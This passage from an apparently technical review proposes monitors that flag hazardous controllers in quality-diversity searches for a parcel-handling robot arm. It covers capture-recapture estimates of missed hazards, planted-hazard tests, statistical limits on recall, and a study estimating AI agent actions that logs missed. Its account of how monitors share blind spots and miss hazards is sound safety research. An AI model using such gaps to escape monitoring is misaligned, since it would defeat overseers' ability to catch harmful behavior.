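Lu and colleagues also asked people to check the results of the first run, and these reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with the reviewers' scores, with an F1 of 0.86 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The automatic scoring accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones, and agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. This is a problem for a safety test because some of the most dangerous skills are also difficult to judge.

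The experiments used only single-turn text tasks and did not measure how many hazardous skills ACD would find or miss. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are now old, and newer models could probably propose harder tests and score them better.

A similar method might work for the parcel arm, although this is only a proposal. A language model would read a description of the depot, the simulator and the existing axes, then suggest situations they leave out, such as a heavier parcel, a weaker grip or a person who steps half a meter to the left. After checking the code for these tests in a sealed simulator, the team could run 100 of them on each of the 400 elites. This would take 40,000 simulations, or 0.4 percent of a run of ten million. The team should also test a sample of discarded solutions.

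When a test reveals a new harm, the team can add a recorded axis for it and apply that axis to the log. Some harms would need new simulations, because the log of a run with light parcels can't show what happens with heavy ones.

### Systems that came after ACD

Several later systems make parts of this search more efficient, but most need more guidance about what to look for. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) starts with a chosen domain and uses a language model to divide it into capabilities. Its system, ACE, estimates how well the subject would do across these capabilities and tests those expected to be most informative. This could save a lot of testing, but given a domain such as "parcel delivery", ACE might never test whether the arm can throw things at people.

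Other systems need a description of the failure. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, which takes a failure described in words and searches for varied prompts that trigger it. The auditing method BLOOM also starts from a written description of a behavior, and *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) extends it to find examples more often while keeping the conversations plausible. These methods would be most useful after someone has found the first controller that throws a parcel and wants to know how many others can do the same.

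AC/DC, from *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), is the closest system to a QD archive with growing axes. It evolves an archive of language models and an archive of tasks together. A scientist model keeps rewriting the tasks to make them newer and more complex. Dominated Novelty Search selects the language models by their skill vectors, which summarize how they perform on the tasks. The measurements therefore change during the run.

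AC/DC would need two changes to work as a hazard monitor. Its tasks steer the search, so the monitor would have to run hazard tests separately and record the results without using them to guide the search. AC/DC also filters out tasks that appear impossible, but a monitor should keep a well-designed hazard test that no solution passes yet, because the first pass would be the warning.

### Estimating what two searches missed

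A team can use the overlap between two searches to estimate roughly how many hazardous controllers it has yet to find. Suppose one reviewer examines movements with high reconstruction errors and finds 40 hazardous controllers. Another runs tests proposed by a language model on the same logged controllers and finds 30. If 20 controllers are on both lists, the team knows of 50 in total.

The first search found 20 of the second search's 30 controllers, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the hazardous controllers in the log, then its 40 finds suggest a total of

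N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

so about 10 remain unseen. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, a form of capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate unrecorded deaths. It multiplies the numbers found by only one source and divides by the number found by both, which here gives 20 × 10 / 20 = 10.

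Chance could easily move the estimated total by about 10 in either direction. Estimates from smaller samples are even less stable. With samples of 8 and 6 finds, the estimate is 24 if they share two finds and 48 if they share only one.

More seriously, the formula assumes the searches are independent. Suppose the log contains 100 hazardous controllers, but 40 of them cross the person's spot between log entries, so neither search can detect them. The two searches could still find 40 and 30 controllers, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 10 unseen controllers when there are actually 50.

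*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states the general rule for disease records. The estimate is too low when two sources tend to find the same cases, and too high when a case in one source is less likely to be in the other. Dividing the log between two reviewers, with one watching fast movements and the other slow ones, would therefore make the hidden number look larger than it is. The review strongly recommends using at least three sources, partly because two alone cannot show how dependent they are.

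*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured how an estimate is affected when two logs miss the same actions. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly interrupting the equipment that delivered two of their activity logs, so both logs lost records during the same interruptions. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions. Estimates from these two logs were too low by 54 actions on average, and their 95 percent intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

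The estimate improved greatly when Theodoro added a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run. This record did not depend on the same equipment. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs set aside for technical faults are all counted as failures.

Even a good combination of sources can fail without warning. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final record could not show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell to 19 percent, but the intervals were barely wider than before. A narrow interval therefore doesn't prove that the searches are independent.

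Theodoro also found that matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, lowered that share from 95 to 40 percent in one environment. A QD team can match individual controllers exactly by their log entries. But to count kinds of hazardous skill, the team must decide whether two slightly different swings are the same kind, and its estimate will depend on that decision.

A hazard monitor can address this by combining searches that probably share blind spots before calculating the overlap. The Bohol researchers merged two closely linked sets of official records, then compared the merged set with church records. Two encoders trained on the same recordings should probably count as one search, as should two language models that tend to miss the same harms.

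A random sample of the log makes a better second search because the recordings are chosen by chance. Suppose reviewers watch 2,000 random recordings of four seconds each, which takes a little over two hours, and find 10 hazardous movements. If the first search found 6 of those 10, its estimated recall is 60 percent, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 26 to 88 percent. For a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 movements, the sample would probably contain no cases. Reviewers can also miss harms that the recordings don't show or that they don't recognize, so the team should separately hide a known hazard from the monitor's designers and see whether the monitor catches it.

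## Testing the monitor with known hazards

A team can measure how often its monitor works only if it already knows whether some of the solutions are hazardous. It can plant known hazardous solutions in a run and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. The protocol proposed here borrows from software testing and from tests of whether AI agents notice changes in their surroundings. A reviewer could require this test before accepting a claim that descriptors give early warning.

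1. Someone who did not design the axes collects hazardous solutions of several kinds, along with harmless controls.
2. This person shows the designers some of the kinds and keeps the others secret.
3. The designers fix their axes, limits and alarm rules.
4. The team plants the solutions in several runs with different random seeds.
5. The team reports recall for each kind, the number of evaluations before the alarm, and false alarms per 100,000 evaluations. It reports the same figures for two other monitors.

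### Choosing what to plant

For the parcel arm, the planted hazards could include fast swings, thrown parcels and slow movements that press the person against a wall. A sealed run that searches along the speed axis would supply plenty of fast swings. But that axis can already measure all of them, so a test using only fast swings would overstate recall. The other hazards need other sources, such as handwritten controllers or a separate run that rewards throwing.

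Known hazards can also come from accident records. *PRL a Mutation Testing Pipeline for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derived its artificial faults from real ones collected from software repositories. It calls this kind of testing promising, especially if the artificial faults resemble real ones. A planted-hazard test likewise assumes that the planted hazards resemble real ones.

The planted solutions must not be too easy to detect. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents playing Angry Birds could cope with new physical effects. Each trial began with normal tasks and then switched to changed ones. The researchers point out that detection was trivial because the changed tasks needed a different solution, so an agent only had to notice that its usual one had stopped working.

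A hand-written swing could be just as easy to spot if it were the only solution in the log without a parent, or if it took twice as long as the others to deliver the parcel. Each planted hazard should therefore have a harmless partner made in the same way, with similar fitness and a plausible parent. If the monitor flags both, it is probably responding to signs of planting rather than to the hazard.

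### Why some kinds must stay secret

In *FaultLens*, Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026) measured how much a test can overestimate a method's performance when the method has already seen the kinds of fault being tested. They took 20 generated programs that choose database indexes and altered each one in 98 ways meant to cause faults from 13 families. They also made 10 harmless changes to each program as controls.

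The task was to pick the 32 test inputs, out of 1,620 or 2,700, that would expose the most faults in later programs. One method chose inputs that together caught the most known faults. A hybrid method chose half its inputs that way and the other half for variety, without using the known faults.

| Faults in the test | Inputs chosen for known faults | Half chosen for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar families, new programs | 98.1% caught | 99.0% caught |
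| Families withheld from the method | 84.6% caught | 94.9% caught |

The rows average the faults differently, so only comparisons within a row are safe. The two methods look equally good until the test withholds whole families of faults. Even the hybrid, when it had not seen the family of faults that shift a program's timing, caught only 68.8 percent of them. Similarly, a monitor designed around swings might catch nearly every new swing but miss most throws.

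Liu and colleagues also tried ranking inputs by how many known faults each one caught by itself. The top 32 caught 81.8 percent of the faults in the familiar families, fewer than the 95.6 percent that random inputs caught on average, because many of the top inputs caught the same faults. A designer who scores hazard axes one at a time could similarly choose several that detect the same hazards.

A kind of hazard kept secret from the designers is useful for only one test of the monitor. After they see the results, they can add an axis for it, such as one for thrown parcels, so the next version needs a test with a new secret kind.

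### Running the trials

The simulator should evaluate a planted controller exactly as if the algorithm had produced it. If the team keeps the controller out of the archive, the trial shows whether the monitor reacts to a single hazardous movement. To test an alarm triggered by a sudden rise, the team must let the controller compete and breed in a separate copy of the run.

Detection delay should be measured from when the hazard first becomes observable, as *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) does. If the team plants a swing at evaluation 200,000 and the monitor first flags it or one of its descendants at 206,500, the delay is 6,500 evaluations. An alarm at 203,000 on an unrelated harmless movement does not count as a detection.

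The average delay can mislead because it leaves out the hazards that the monitor never caught. A monitor that misses every difficult hazard may look faster than one that catches them late. So the team should also report what share of all planted hazards the monitor caught within a fixed number of evaluations, such as 10,000.

Recall should be reported separately for each kind of hazard. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports on an agent that played Monopoly while an independent evaluator changed the game. In each trial of 100 games, the evaluator introduced a change in one game and kept it for the rest. The agent's detection score ranged from 32 to 90 percent across nine combinations of type of change and difficulty, a range that the simple average of 56 percent would have hidden.

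The team also needs runs without planted hazards to measure false alarms. The study of world models could treat every detection in its unchanged environment as false, but a QD run may find hazards that nobody planted, so someone has to review the alarms before counting them as false. The team should not quote the precision from a run with planted hazards, because precision depends on how common the hazards are, and the team chose that.

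### Two monitors to compare it with

The team can compare the descriptor monitor with a classifier that reads the full behavior record. They should train the classifier on the same known hazards that the axis designers saw and set its threshold so that it raises as many false alarms as the descriptor monitor. Although the classifier has more information, it may do worse when trained on forty swings, especially on kinds of hazard kept secret from the designers. This is because a person who writes an axis can use knowledge that the examples do not contain.

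The other comparison is a direct test for the hazard that doesn't use descriptors. Every 20,000 evaluations, the software could run all 400 elites in a simulator with a dummy in the person's place. In a run of one million evaluations, this adds 50 × 400 = 20,000 simulations, or 2 percent. A hazardous elite that stays in the archive would be tested after about 10,000 evaluations on average. The direct test would miss swings that never became elites or that were replaced in the archive between tests.

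The descriptor monitor should get the same 20,000 simulations, which it could use to recheck solutions that raised an alarm. If either alternative catches more hazards with the same number of simulations and no more false alarms, the descriptor adds little. The team should also list which hazards each monitor caught, because a weaker monitor may still be worth keeping if it catches throws that the others miss.

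### What sixty catches can prove

Suppose the monitor catches all 60 of the planted hazards. If it really misses a share p of such hazards, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9 percent

so a miss rate of about 5 percent is still compatible with a perfect result at 95 percent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples above 30.

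| Planted hazards, all caught | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

One miss among the 60 would raise the limit to just under 8 percent.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* also applies the shortcut to subgroups of patients, using each subgroup's own sample size. Similarly, 60 hazards split evenly among six kinds give only 10 per kind. The monitor could catch all 10 test throws and still miss a quarter of throws in general.

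The formula also assumes independent cases. If the team plants six different swings in ten runs each, it has 60 results from only six swings. If the monitor's response depends mostly on the swing rather than the seed, the limit is closer to 39 percent, the value for six cases. The team would get a better measure of recall from more varied hazards than from more seeds, which help to measure noise.

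Testing the monitor on swings, however many, doesn't show whether it can detect throws. If a team treats five secret kinds of hazard as a sample of all kinds, a monitor that catches all five could still miss 45 percent of kinds. Even that figure assumes that the team drew the five at random from every possible kind of hazard, which is impossible.

### Searching for failures in a fixed system

The closest published experiments use QD to find situations in which a finished system fails. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, each solution was a starting situation for a trained controller, such as the initial push on a simulated lunar lander. The descriptor recorded what the controller then did, such as where the lander first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. Fitness was higher when the controller earned less reward.

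Each method ran 5,000 tests per task, with ten seeds. The table shows how many failures the methods found compared with random testing. MDPFuzz is an existing tool that favors tests leading to unfamiliar sequences of events.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Lunar lander | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
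| Taxi | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Random testing is a more useful baseline here than MDPFuzz. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) found that MDPFuzz usually did worse than a version of itself without the component that looks for unfamiliar sequences.

The performance of novelty search depended heavily on the choice of descriptor. Across four pairs of axes on the walker, it found from about 20 percent fewer failures than random testing to 90 percent more. MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 percent more failures than random testing.

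Filling more cells with failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. On the lunar lander, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more cells with failures than random testing, yet the final states of the failed landings were less varied. The researchers suggest that the lander touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. A hazard monitor that counted each flagged cell as a separate hazard could likewise overcount hazards.

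The 2024 experiments removed all randomness from the simulations. In the 2026 journal version, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues repeated tests in simulations with randomness and used the varying results to build a general descriptor that needs no knowledge of the task. They concluded that QD finds more varied faults "without significantly reducing fault discovery", which is more modest than the 2024 claim of large gains.

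An independent comparison was less favorable. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) chose agents that failed at most 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They counted the tests each method needed to find one failure and averaged the counts over 20 repetitions. Their own method, prior random testing, spreads its tests evenly but favors situations that a person would expect to be difficult.

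| Task | MAP-Elites | Random testing | Prior random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,617 | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar lander | 567 | 533 | 70 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 656 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Walking humanoid | 1,789 | 1,261 | 525 |

MAP-Elites was slower than random testing on three of the four tasks, though only slightly on the lunar lander. On the pole task, every successful test earned the same reward, so fitness could not guide the search. MAP-Elites also missed one whole region of failures there, and Lin and colleagues think running more tests would hardly have helped.

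The two studies can both be right, because one counted all the failures and the other measured the time to the first. MAP-Elites keeps mutating a failure once it has found one, which raises the total. The time to the first failure matters more for an early warning, and a simple method that used a person's guess about difficulty was much faster than MAP-Elites on that measure. This is a good reason to require the direct test as a comparison.

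Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied QD to driving in *CaDRE*. They took three real 15-second traffic scenes and altered the steering and acceleration of one vehicle near the test car. A simple rule-based driver controlled the test car, and braked and swerved if another vehicle came close. A scenario scored 1 if the altered vehicle hit the test car and 0 if it hit another vehicle. Otherwise, the score was higher the closer the altered vehicle came to the test car.

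The archive had 4,000 cells, with axes for the average change in steering, the time of impact and the direction of impact. CaDRE filled 54 to 57 percent of the cells, while the best alternative in each scene filled less than 30 percent. Comparing coverage favors CaDRE because the other methods did not search along these axes. A filled cell may also hold a near miss instead of a crash. But CaDRE's scenarios also had higher average scores in all three scenes.

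Both lines of work keep the system under test fixed and search over changes to its surroundings, whereas a hazard monitor faces new controllers throughout a run. A testing method that finds many failures can supply hazards to plant when testing a monitor, but the number of failures it finds does not measure the monitor's recall.

### Looking again for a direct test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested descriptors as hazard monitors. The proposed selective discovery benchmark would test prevention instead. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) comes closest in purpose. Its algorithm evolves driving-style scenarios together with the behavior of a machine-learning component to find which combinations are unsafe. It saves the component's inputs and outputs to help engineers design safety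 monitors, including for later versions of the component. However, it does not use a QD descriptor to signal hazards.

Newer work on descriptors has other aims. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) trains language-model agents to solve a task in several ways, using descriptors chosen by the user. It leaves practitioners responsible for keeping the varied behavior safe.

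The puck task that Grillotti and Cully used for AURORA would make an easy first experiment. Its simulator already records the puck's path, so a researcher could mark part of the table as forbidden and plant movements that send the puck through it. The experiment could compare three alarms, based on the puck's final position, AURORA's learned axes, and a classifier that takes all 100 numbers of the path as input.
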